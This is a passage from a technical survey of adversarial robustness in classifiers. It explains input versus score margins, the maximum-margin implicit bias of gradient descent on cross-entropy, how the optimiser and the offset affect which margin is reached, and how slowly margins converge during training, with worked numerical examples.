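For l-infinity perturbations, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With several classes, Elsayed and colleagues estimate the distance to the decision boundary by comparing the correct class with each wrong class. For each pair, they divide the difference between the two scores by the size of the difference between their gradients, then take the smallest result.

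A large score margin thus gives a small input margin if the function is steep. At x = 1, the classifier g has a score margin of 1 and a slope of 100, so the formula gives a distance of 0.01, which is correct. At x = −1, g is flat, so the formula gives an infinite distance, but the boundary is 1.99 away. The formula can fail because the gradient describes the function only near the point, and the slope may change before the boundary.

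Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turn the approximation into a guarantee by using the largest slope anywhere in a ball of radius R around x. To change the label, a perturbation must either leave the ball or eliminate the score margin at no more than that slope. The input margin is therefore at least the smaller of R and the score margin divided by the largest slope, for any choice of R. For g at x = −1, a ball of radius 1.98 contains only the flat part, so the guarantee is 1.98, very close to the true input margin. (The theorem assumes smooth functions, so strictly the corner in g needs a little rounding.) For linear classifiers, the bound is exact.

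A cruder version uses one limit L on steepness for the whole input space, as Prach and Lampert's certificates do with L = 1. For a correctly classified input, the guaranteed l2 distance to the decision boundary is then the gap between the top two scores divided by (√2·L). Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) apply this to temperature scaling in *LiST*. Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident networks by dividing all the scores by a constant after training. The constant divides both the gap and L, so it cancels. Temperature scaling can therefore make a network's confidence more accurate, but it doesn't change the boundary or the guaranteed distance.

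Hein and Andriushchenko observe that minimising cross-entropy already enlarges the numerator in this conversion, the score gap, but that the denominator has to be controlled separately. They therefore added a penalty on the gradients. If the classifier were a signed distance function, whose output is plus or minus the distance to the boundary, the score margin would equal the input margin and the loss would measure distance. That requires a slope of 1, which nothing in ordinary training enforces.

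Score margins can still be informative within a single trained network. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the l-infinity input margins of 10,000 test images in a range of adversarially trained CIFAR networks, using an attack that looks for the nearest boundary point. In most of the networks, images with larger score margins also tended to have larger input margins, with a correlation of up to 0.86. In two networks the relationship was much weaker. The paper also shows that a limit on steepness does not by itself guarantee that the two margins rank images in the same order, because it caps how large a score margin can be at a given distance from the boundary but allows it to be much smaller. A ranking of images within one network also cannot be used to determine which of two networks has the more distant boundary.

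### What unlimited data would settle

The loss on a finite training set leaves the boundary between the training points undetermined. More data would fill some of the gaps. With unlimited data, the average training loss of a fixed classifier approaches its standard risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution. For the 0-1 loss, the standard risk is the probability of mislabelling a random input. A Bayes classifier, which gives every input its most probable label, minimizes this probability.

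*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala et al., 2018) works out when minimising the standard risk is enough for robustness. It counts a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the trained classifier's label but not the label given by a reference classifier, which could be a person. Turning a 7 into a genuine 1 doesn't count, because the reference classifier's label changes too.

In the idealised case where the reference is the unique Bayes classifier, minimising the standard risk over all possible classifiers yields a classifier that agrees with the reference everywhere, so no perturbation can make the two disagree.

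Under the usual definition of robust accuracy, which compares the predicted label after the perturbation with the original true label, even a Bayes classifier can be suboptimal. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which the Bayes classifier assigns a short interval around zero to its own class. Never predicting that class causes more mistakes on clean inputs but lowers the robust risk. This can happen because the robust risk at an input depends on the labels assigned throughout its neighbourhood, so it can't be minimised one input at a time as the standard risk can.

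Suggala and colleagues show that this conflict disappears if some Bayes classifier's boundary is further from the data than the permitted perturbation. Adding the usual adversarial term to the objective then does not reduce accuracy. In one of their linear examples, the lowest possible error is 30% and the Bayes margin is 1. Training with perturbations up to size 1 kept the error at 30%. Larger perturbations could raise it, but only when the adversarial term had a large weight.

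Their positive result for standard training requires unlimited data, an unrestricted choice of classifier, exact minimisation and a unique Bayes classifier. They show how it can fail when one of these is missing. If the choice is restricted, for example to linear classifiers, the classifier with the lowest standard risk may not be the most robust one available.

A classifier can also lose robustness if training stops just short of the minimum loss. Suppose the first input is 10 or −10 according to the label, another 10,000 inputs are 0, and every input then has independent random noise with standard deviation 1 added to it. The best classifier uses only the first input, and an adversary has to change that input by about 10 to fool it. Suppose training also gives each of the other inputs a weight of 0.02 in the score. The error rate is still only about 4 in a million, so no realistic test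 set would show a difference in clean accuracy. But the absolute weights now sum to 201, so changing every input by 0.05 is enough to flip the classification of a typical example.

The last condition, a unique Bayes classifier, probably fails for photographs. The standard risk weights every input by its probability, so the label a classifier gives to an input that never occurs doesn't affect the risk. If two classes are separated by a gap, any boundary inside the gap has the same, minimal standard risk, however close it runs to one of the classes. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that image classes have such gaps. If so, more photographs would show more precisely where each class ends, but they wouldn't determine where in the gap the boundary should go.

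Inputs of zero probability also occur when the data does not use every dimension. Add a third coordinate to the two points from the table and set it to zero for both, giving (2, 0.1, 0) and (−2, −0.1, 0). The weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 20) produce identical scores on these points, and so the same loss of 0.127. The first boundary is at distance 2 from each point, but the second is at about 0.1, because an adversary can cross it with a small change to the third coordinate, which is always zero in the data. The gradient of the loss with respect to the third weight is always zero, so gradient descent leaves that weight at its random starting value. Suggala and colleagues prove that in a setting of this kind, training can reach the lowest possible standard risk and still produce a classifier that small perturbations fool.

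## The boundary that cross-entropy selects in a linear classifier

The logistic loss can get arbitrarily close to zero with any boundary that separates the training data, so a low loss alone doesn't determine which boundary training reaches. Soudry and colleagues worked out which boundary gradient descent reaches for linear classifiers. They assume that some linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. They also leave out the offset b at first, so that f(x) = w·x and every candidate boundary passes through the origin.

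### How the nearest points take over

With the logistic loss, each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training points to the weights:

w ← w + (η/n)·(p₁y₁x₁ + … + pₙyₙxₙ), where pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(sᵢ))

The factor pᵢ scales point i's contribution to the weight update. It is close to 1 for a badly misclassified point and close to exp(−sᵢ) for a point with a large score margin sᵢ. It never reaches zero, so every term in the sum increases w·w* for any weights w* that separate the data. Gradient descent therefore never stops changing the weights, which grow without limit as the loss goes to zero.

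If the weights w have length R, a point at distance d from the boundary has a score margin of R·d and a pull of about exp(−R·d). A point at distance 1.5 pulls about exp(−0.5R) times as hard as a point at distance 1, which is 0.7% as hard for R = 10 and 0.005% for R = 20. As the weights grow, the points nearest the boundary account for almost all of the pull, and the total of earlier changes to the weights becomes negligible compared with the total of later ones. If the direction of w converges, it must converge to that of a sum of the nearest points, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative number. These nearest points are called support vectors.

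A limiting direction that is a non-negative combination of the support vectors has the largest possible l2 margin. Let zᵢ be yᵢxᵢ, let v be the limiting direction, with length 1, and let m be the distance from the boundary to the support vectors, so that v·zᵢ = m for each of them. Since v = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … with non-negative a's, taking the dot product of both sides with v gives 1 = m·(a₁ + a₂ + …), so the a's add up to 1/m. Let u be any other direction of length 1, with margin m′. Every u·zᵢ is at least m′, so v·u is at least m′/m. Both vectors have length 1, so v·u is at most 1, and therefore m′ is at most m.

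The harder part of Soudry and colleagues' proof is to show that the direction does settle down. They prove that

w(t) = ŵ·log t + a much smaller remainder

where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every training point a score margin of at least 1. This is the solution of a support vector machine without an offset. The result holds for any starting weights and any sufficiently small step size, though the margin approaches its maximum only at a rate of 1/log t.

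In the earlier example, nine points are at (1, 2) and one is at (1, 0.1), all with label +1, and their mirror images have label −1. If the weights start at zero, all points have equal weight in the first gradient step, so the step goes in the direction (10, 18.1), close to that of the nine points. The resulting boundary is 0.57 from the single point. As training continues, the direction converges to (1, 0.1) and the distance to 1.005, the largest possible. The nine points have no influence on this limiting boundary, although they make up 90% of the data.

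The boundary depends on how fast the loss falls off. If the loss fell off as 1/s² instead of exponentially, the pull would fall off as 1/s³. Doubling all the score margins would then divide every pull by 8, so distant points would keep their share of the influence. Soudry and colleagues cite a follow-up paper showing that losses with such polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin. They also proved a version of their theorem for cross-entropy with many classes, and in their experiments neither momentum nor stochastic gradients changed the limit.

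Gradient descent on cross-entropy finds the linear boundary through the origin that is furthest from the training data in the l2 norm, even though the loss does not refer to distance. This seems good for robustness, but the result does not extend to other norms or to classifiers with an offset.

### A large margin in one norm can be small in another

Suppose every input has 101 features, x = y·(1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The first feature equals the label, and each of the other 100 has the same sign but a tenth of the size. Gradient descent started from zero moves along (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) at every step, which is also the direction with the maximum l2 margin. The weights (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) give a score margin of 2 and have length √2, so the l2 margin is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.

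The absolute weights add up to 11, so the l-infinity margin is 2/11, or about 0.18. Shifting every feature by 0.19 flips every prediction. A classifier that uses only the first feature has an l-infinity margin of 1. Both classifiers are correct on every unperturbed input.

The 100 weak features together add 1 to the score margin but 10 to the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 weak features, the l2 margin of the gradient descent solution rises to 10.05, while its l-infinity margin falls to 0.10. Using many weak features is the best strategy against l2 perturbations but a bad one against l-infinity perturbations.

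*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) explains which optimiser suits which norm. A perturbation of size ε in a given norm can lower a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. The l2 norm is its own dual, while the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) and the l-infinity norm are duals of each other. The linear classifier that withstands the largest perturbations in a given norm is therefore the one with the smallest weights in the dual norm, among those that give every training point a score margin of at least 1.

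They combine this with a theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues on steepest descent, a family of algorithms that includes gradient descent. Each step changes the weights in the way that lowers the loss fastest for the size of the change, and the choice of norm for measuring size determines the algorithm. With the l2 norm, it is ordinary gradient descent. With the l-infinity norm, it is sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. With the l1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope. On separable data with the exponential loss, each algorithm reaches the largest score margin relative to the size of the weights, as measured by that algorithm's norm.

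For the 101-feature example, starting from zero, the three algorithms give these results:

| Algorithm | Direction of the weights | l1 input margin | l2 input margin | l-infinity input margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 11 | 1.09 | 0.11 |

Each algorithm has the best margin in one column of the table. Every row uses the same model, data and loss, so the differences in margin are due entirely to the optimiser. Faghri and colleagues found the same pattern on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than points, and the gaps between the algorithms widened as the ratio of dimensions to points grew. They conclude that linear models are not inherently weak.

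The architecture can have a similar effect even in linear networks, which stack layers without any nonlinearity and so can represent only linear functions. According to Vardi, gradient flow still leads to the maximum l2 margin if every layer is fully connected, but it favours sparse weights if each layer only rescales its inputs one by one. With two such layers it favours a small l1 norm, which is what l-infinity robustness requires. In the 101-feature example, this would mean relying on the first feature. However, if the starting weights are large, such a network may still show the l2 preference when it is trained only until the loss reaches some fixed value, such as 10⁻¹⁰.

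Faghri and colleagues also cover two-layer linear convolutional networks, for which gradient descent gives the greatest robustness to perturbations whose frequency components are each limited in size.

### Adam and other optimisers

Many networks are trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second plus a small stability constant, so weights move by similar amounts whether their gradients are small or large. This makes Adam resemble sign gradient descent. In a test by Soudry and colleagues on 16 points in the plane, Adam had not reached the maximum l2 margin after 2 million passes over the data.

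*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without the stability constant, Adam converges to the maximum "l-infinity margin". Here l-infinity is the norm of the weights, not of the perturbations, so the classifier is robust to l1 perturbations. For l-infinity perturbations, Adam would be among the worst choices in the table.

Other work had proved that Adam with a positive stability constant eventually reaches the maximum l2 margin, as gradient descent does. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows how both results can be true. Adam's steps resemble sign gradient descent until the gradients become small compared with the constant, and ordinary gradient descent after that. By then the weights are large, so their direction takes much longer to change.

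For typical schedules of shrinking step sizes, the time until the steps come to resemble gradient descent grows as a power of log(1/c), where c is the stability constant. The time until the boundary gets substantially closer to the l2 solution grows as a power of 1/c. With the usual default of c = 10⁻⁸, log(1/c) is about 18 and 1/c is 100 million, though the theory does not determine the exponent on 1/c. In Fan and Szepesvári's experiments with the smallest constant, about 83% of the gap in l2 margin remained after the steps had come to resemble gradient descent.

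These results assume that each step uses the whole training set. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the maximum l2 margin if it uses one example at a time. Signum is a version of sign gradient descent with momentum, and the type of margin it maximises does not depend on the batch size. Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) cites a proof that an exact version of Muon maximises a different margin, measured relative to the spectral norm of the weights.

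The implications for nonlinear networks are much less clear. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, trained networks on seven datasets with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and the related RMSProp. The networks had similar clean accuracy, but those trained with stochastic gradient descent were the most robust to random noise, l2 attacks and l-infinity attacks. This agrees with the table, where gradient descent beats sign gradient descent in both the l2 and l-infinity columns.

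*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a contrary result for two-layer ReLU networks trained on synthetic clusters. Gradient descent produced a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin, while Adam produced a nonlinear one closer to the best possible classifier. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), the better of two optimisers for robust training depended on the architecture. We therefore can't use the linear theory to choose an optimiser for a deep network.

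### The offset

When the classifier has an offset b, gradient descent treats it as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. Soudry and colleagues' theorem then applies to the extended points (x, 1), so training approaches the classifier that minimises ‖w‖² + b² subject to every score margin being at least 1. A support vector machine instead minimises ‖w‖² and leaves b free, because the l2 input margin depends only on ‖w‖. Soudry and colleagues pointed out this difference, and Nar and colleagues showed how much it can matter.

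One training point is at (11, 1) with label +1, and another is at (9, 1) with label −1. They are 2 apart, so the best possible margin is 1, with a vertical boundary halfway between them. Both solutions in the table give each point a score margin of exactly 1.

| Solution | w | b | ‖w‖² | ‖w‖² + b² | l2 input margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | (1, 0) | −10 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
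| Cross-entropy with gradient descent | (1, −5) | −5 | 26 | 51 | 0.196 |

To put the boundary at 10, the classifier has to subtract 10 from the first coordinate. If the offset does this alone, it adds 10² = 100 to the total. But the second coordinate equals 1 for both points, so its weight can supply part of the −10. Splitting the −10 equally between the weight and the offset adds only 5² + 5² = 50. The classifier's outputs on the training points stay the same, but the boundary is now steeply tilted. Raising the second coordinate of (11, 1) from 1 to a little over 1.2 is enough to change its label.

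The second coordinate doesn't have to be exactly constant. If it is 1.01 for the first point and 0.99 for the second, the margin is 0.197.

Nar and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. Suppose the two classes are linearly separable, and there are perpendicular directions r₁, r₂, … of length 1 along which all the training points have the same coordinate, so that rₖ·x = Δₖ for every training point x. Let γ be the best possible l2 margin. Let w and B be the weights and offset that gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches, scaled so that the lowest score in the positive class is exactly 2 above the highest score in the negative class. Then the margin is at most

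1/√(1/γ² + B²·(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …))

In the example, γ = 1, B = −5 and the only Δ is 1, which gives 1/√26 = 0.196.

The proof uses the same sum of training points as before. In the limit, w is a sum of terms aᵢyᵢxᵢ with non-negative aᵢ. The offset is the sum of aᵢyᵢ with the same aᵢ, because its input is always 1. Taking the product of w with rₖ replaces every xᵢ by Δₖ, so

w·rₖ = B·Δₖ

The weights therefore have a component along every direction in which the data is constant, unless B or Δₖ is zero. Let u be w with these components removed. By Pythagoras, ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + B²·(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …).

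The removed components add the same amount to every training score, so u still separates the two classes by a gap of 2. With the boundary halfway across the gap, u would have a margin of 1/‖u‖. No margin exceeds γ, so ‖u‖ is at least 1/γ. The actual boundary lies within the gap, so the nearer class has a score margin of at most 1 and is at most 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. Substituting the expression for ‖w‖² gives the theorem.

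If training starts from zero weights and zero offset, w·rₖ = B·Δₖ holds after every step, because w and b accumulate the same pulls. The bound therefore applies as soon as the classifier separates the data, and more training cannot remove the unwanted components while B stays away from zero.

If the r's include every direction in which the data are constant, the sum of the Δₖ² is the squared distance from the origin to the flat subspace that contains the data. A line and a ten-dimensional subspace at the same distance give the same sum. Nar and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they argue that a poor margin becomes more likely as the data occupy fewer dimensions, because the sum then has more terms.

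B also depends on that distance. If the second coordinate in the example is 10 for both points instead of 1, B shrinks from −5 to about −0.1 and the margin rises to 0.71. The margin is also 0.71 if the second coordinate is 0.1. A value of 1 gives the smallest margin, because the weight and the offset then contribute equally. Moving the points away from the origin along the first coordinate reduces the margin much more. With (101, 1) and (99, 1), the best margin is still 1, but cross-entropy reaches only 0.02.

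### Whether this happens inside networks

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs, called features, are the outputs of the layer before it. Nar and colleagues suggest that these features often lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and that this gives the last layer a poor margin.

They measured this on CIFAR-10, in a four-layer network like the one they used for planes and horses. The second-to-last layer has 84 outputs. After training with gradient descent and momentum, the features of the training images occupied only two dimensions. With Adam, or with batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs during training), the first 20 principal components captured almost all the variation.

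They also proved that, if the second-to-last layer is linear and its weights start at zero, the features of all images lie on a single line. But that line passes through the origin, so every Δₖ is zero and the theorem's bound is γ, which predicts no loss of margin. Low dimension would matter in the CIFAR-10 network only if the subspace were some distance from the origin. That is plausible because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is usually well above zero, but the measurements of variation do not establish it.

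Another simple remedy is to subtract the mean of the data from every point. In the example, this moves the two points to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and gradient descent then reaches w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a margin of 1. Dekel (2016), in *Linear Learning with Sparse Data*, recommends this centring for linear classifiers trained with an explicit penalty on ‖w‖² + b², because the b² term makes the solution depend on where the data lie relative to the origin.

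Centring moves the subspace so that it passes through the origin, which always makes the Δₖ zero. It does not always recover the support vector machine's solution, because the best offset for centred data may not be zero, for example when one class has many more points than the other. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) proves that penalising the offset changes nothing when the best offset is zero. Any other solution has at least as large a ‖w‖², and its b² cannot reduce the total ‖w‖² + b².

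Raising the offset's learning rate also increases the margin. In the example, making it 100 times that of the other weights raises the margin from 0.196 to 0.995. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the poor margin comes from the combination of the loss, uncentred data and the way gradient descent treats the offset. Nar and colleagues say that poor margins are not peculiar to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses would probably produce them too.

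Even when the last layer has a poor margin, the input margin may be large. In the example, the nearby part of the boundary can be reached only by changing the second coordinate. If that coordinate were a feature equal to 1 for every possible image, no change to the pixels could alter it, and an attacker would have to change the first feature by 1, as with the best boundary. The input margin therefore depends on whether small perturbations of an image can push its features out of the subspace that contains the training features, which the rank of the training features does not determine.

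Conversely, a large margin in the last layer does not guarantee a large input margin, because small changes to the input may cause large changes in the output of the earlier layers. Ngnawé and colleagues mention an extreme case called neural collapse, which can occur when training continues long after the network fits its data. All training images of a class then have almost the same features, and so almost the same margin in the last layer, even if their distances to the boundary in pixel space differ greatly. Nar and colleagues observed a gap between the two margins with a loss that provably maximises the margin of a linear classifier. When they applied it to a network's features, it failed to produce a large margin in the input space.

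## How slowly the boundary moves after training accuracy reaches 100 percent

With endless training, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves a linear boundary toward the largest possible l2 margin. Real training often stops soon after the classifier fits its training data, when the boundary may still be far from that limit.

The loss's exponential tail leads to the maximum margin but also makes convergence slow. If a point's score margin s grows at the rate exp(−s), in proportion to the point's contribution to the gradient, then exp(s) grows at a constant rate, so s is about ln t after t steps. Raising s by 1 therefore multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7.

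This is why the error in a linear classifier's direction shrinks only like 1/ln t. Soudry and colleagues contrast this with the training loss, which falls like 1/t. Halving the error means doubling ln t, which squares the number of steps and takes the loss from, say, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. The validation loss can rise in the meantime, because growing scores increase the loss on each remaining mistake. Someone who stops training when it starts to rise may therefore stop while the margin is still improving.

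### Two neurons and two training points

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that a very small ReLU network is just as slow. Its input is a single number x:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

There are two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the loss is exponential. The best boundary is at 0, with an input margin of 1.

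Gradient flow reaches this boundary in the limit. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) helped to establish that gradient flow leads to a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training point a score margin of at least 1. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for a solution but may not be optimal. Smorodinsky and colleagues checked every pattern of active neurons and found only one KKT point here, apart from rescaling. It has (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so f(x) = x between the training points. The limit is therefore as robust as possible, which is not true of every ReLU network.

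Gradient descent has the same limit. Once the average loss is below 0.5, the network classifies both points correctly, and each neuron eventually becomes active at only one of them. From then on, each step adds (η/2)·exp(−w₁ − b₁) to both w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays fixed. Each step also raises b₂ and lowers w₂ by equal amounts, so w₂ + b₂ stays fixed. The score margins at the two points, w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂, both grow like ln t, and the difference between them goes to zero.

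The boundary is where the two neurons cancel, at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches half the sum of the two fixed quantities, a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that for any fixed step size up to 0.5, and for almost all starting weights with a loss below 0.5, the gap between the input margin and its best value shrinks at the rate 1/ln t, neither faster nor slower. The exceptions are starting weights that make the constant zero.

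Halving the gap that remains after 10,000 steps requires doubling the natural log of the step count from 9.2 to 18.4, which happens at about 100 million steps. The gap halves again at about 10¹⁶ steps.

For example, let the starting weights be w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.4, with both biases zero and a step size of 0.1. The network classifies both points correctly throughout.

| Steps | Training loss | Position of the boundary | Input margin |
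| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.027 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.860 |
| 1 million | 0.00001 | 0.092 | 0.908 |
| 100 million | 0.0000001 | 0.068 | 0.932 |

With zero biases, the boundary happens to start in the best position. But the score margin is 2.8 at one point and only 0.4 at the other, so the second point pushes the boundary away 11 times as hard as the first. The boundary is furthest from the best position after about 300 steps, and it takes more than 500,000 steps to move halfway back.

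Smorodinsky and colleagues proved a lower bound on the boundary's distance from 0 when w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3 and w₂ starts between −0.5 and 0. The bound is loose (0.015 after 10,000 steps in this example). The usual random initialisation falls within these ranges about once in 650 runs, whereas the 1/ln t theorem covers far more starting points. Gradient flow follows nearly the same path, with ηt as its time, so the finite step size doesn't cause the delay.

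Of 10,000 simulations from random starting weights with zero biases, only 2,368 reached a small loss, because training succeeded only if w₁ started positive and w₂ negative. The numerator settled in all the successful runs, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of these runs it settled at 1 or more, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre would require a denominator of about 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

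The boundary in this model never stays close to a training point for long. The median value of the constant is about 0.38, so after 10,000 steps a typical successful run has a boundary within roughly 0.05 of the centre and about 95% of the best margin. The theorem describes how long it takes to gain the remaining few percent.

The delay can leave a linear classifier much further from its best margin. Suppose 1,000 training points are at (0.1, 0.995) and one is at (0.1, −0.995), all with label +1, and the boundary passes through the origin. The best weights point along (1, 0) and give a margin of 0.1. With the exponential loss, a step size of 1 and weights that start at zero, the 1,000 points push the second weight up to about 3.5, where the lone point's pull balances theirs. The second weight then stays there, and the boundary turns only as the first weight grows. Training accuracy reaches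 100% after about 48,000 steps, when the boundary is right next to the lone point. The margin is 46% of the best possible after a million steps and 69% after 100 million.

### How the tail of the loss affects the speed and the limit

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, examined whether a different loss would speed up convergence. They studied linear classifiers trained with losses that fall off faster than any power of the score margin, all of which lead to the maximum l2 margin. With a fixed step size, losses with an exponential tail converge to it fastest, at a rate of 1/ln t.

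A lighter tail such as exp(−s²) makes the gradients vanish sooner, and the rate can drop to 1/√(ln t). At that rate, the gap at step 10,000 would not halve until step 10¹⁶. A heavier tail such as exp(−√s) lets the weights grow faster, but balancing 1,000 points against one then takes a larger difference in score. The error in direction therefore grows too, and the rate is again no better than 1/ln t. Nacson and colleagues were surprised that the exponential tail gave the best rate, and they had no intuitive explanation. Adding layers to a linear network hardly changes the rate.

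With the hinge loss, training typically stops once every score margin reaches 1, and the boundary stays wherever it is at that point.

Losses with polynomial tails let the weights grow much faster, but the boundary may converge to a worse position. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, compared gradient descent with a procedure that minimises the loss under a limit on the size of the weights and then gradually raises the limit. If the weights converge in direction under either method, they converge to the same direction under both. The limiting boundary can therefore be worked out from the loss and the data alone.

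They used this to show that with a loss of 1/sᵇ, the final margin can be as small as a constant times n^(−1/(b+1)) for n training points, even when a much larger margin is available. In the example with 1,001 points, training with a loss that falls like 1/s reaches about 6% of the best margin, and more training does not improve it. Ji and colleagues also constructed a loss that alternates between exp(−s) and 1/s so that the boundary never settles. What happens when training stops early remained an open question.

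Rounding can stop the boundary from moving altogether. Prieto and colleagues found that when a training example's computed cross-entropy rounds to zero, the gradient through the correct class's score becomes exactly zero. In their arithmetic tasks, test accuracy stopped improving when this began, which happened sooner with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. When they replaced the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows linearly, learning continued without any penalty on the weights. But this change gives the loss a polynomial tail, which could worsen the final margin of a linear classifier.

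### Faster methods

One remedy is to divide each step by the current loss, so that the steps don't shrink as the gradients vanish. The weights then grow in proportion to t instead of ln t. Nacson and colleagues proved a rate of (ln t)/√t for a version of this method, and later work improved it to 1/t.

Wang, Min and Wu explain in *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) why even loss-scaled steps are fairly slow. In the example with 1,001 points, the second weight still settles near 3.5, and the error shrinks only as the first weight grows. Their method, progressive rescaling, also multiplies all the weights by a constant greater than 1 every few steps. This does not move the boundary, but it raises the second weight above 3.5, so the lone point pulls harder than the other 1,000 together. The next steps bring the second weight back towards 3.5,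 while the first weight keeps its increase. Each round therefore shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor.

The table gives the proven rates for linear classifiers, without constants. Dual acceleration is a momentum method.

| Method | Gap to the best margin after t steps | Step at which the gap is half its size at step 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 1/ln t | 100 million |
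| Loss-scaled steps | 1/t | 20,000 |
| Dual acceleration | 1/t² | about 14,100 |
| Progressive rescaling | exponentially small | 10,000 plus a fixed number |

The exponential rate requires that the support vectors span the data and that the rescaling begin after a warm-up. The support vectors did not span the data for 64-pixel images of digits. Rescaling still increased the margin faster on these images than the first two methods in the table, but Wang and colleagues had to rescale less aggressively.

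Smorodinsky and colleagues doubt that these methods carry over to neural networks. They may not lead to the same boundary as ordinary gradient descent, and very large steps can overshoot or permanently switch off ReLU neurons. The methods can still train networks, however. In Nacson and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, loss-scaled steps computed on the whole training set cut test error from 9.90% to 6.93%, although ordinary stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay reached 4.45%. Wang and colleagues also reported better test accuracy with rescaling in a deep network, but neither group measured robustness.

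### Larger networks

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that if such a small network is this slow, a large one is very unlikely to be faster, since the same pair of neurons could occur inside it. This is plausible but unproven. A slow pair of neurons need not slow the boundary if other neurons determine where it lies.

Lyu and Li's theory supports part of the argument. In a homogeneous network with L layers and no biases after the first, the size of the weights grows with training time t like (ln t)^(1/L). Scores grow as the L-th power of the weights' size, so they grow like ln t at any depth.

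Lyu and Li also trained a convolutional network on MNIST and tracked the normalised margin, which is the smallest score margin divided by the product of the layers' weight norms. After 10,000 passes over the data, it was about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and about 0.0012 with loss-scaled steps.

They then attacked five snapshots from a loss-scaled run. As the training loss fell from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹²⁰, accuracy under l2 attacks rose noticeably. As it fell further to 10⁻⁸⁸², the normalised margin more than doubled, but accuracy under the larger perturbations improved little or not at all. Ordinary training would have stopped before any of these gains, because even the first snapshot had a lower loss than standard 32-bit cross-entropy can represent.

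In other experiments, networks changed much faster than 1/ln t would allow. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after test accuracy had levelled off. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images. Over that period, a gap proportional to 1/ln t would shrink by only a quarter. Humayun and colleagues observed that the places where the network's slope changes moved away from the training points and gathered near the decision boundary, which two neurons can hardly reproduce. They did not see the effect in networks with batch normalisation.

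Their attack follows the gradient of the loss, so it may make these networks look more robust than they are. Long training on cross-entropy makes networks very confident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, which leaves such an attack with no direction to follow.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and still found that robustness rose late in training. But the perturbations were only 0.03 per pixel on MNIST, so the near-complete robustness of the ResNet18 remains doubtful. In the Pythia language models, robustness to changes in the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each piece of text) began to rise relatively earlier in training. Fahradyan and colleagues suspect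 this is because the models' training set is much larger.

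## Why maximum-margin training gives fragile ReLU networks

For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly moves the boundary towards the largest l2 input margin possible for the data. ReLU networks also approach a kind of maximum margin, but theirs is the score margin relative to the size of the weights. A network can do very well on that measure even if its boundary passes close to every training point.

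### The parameter-space margin theorem

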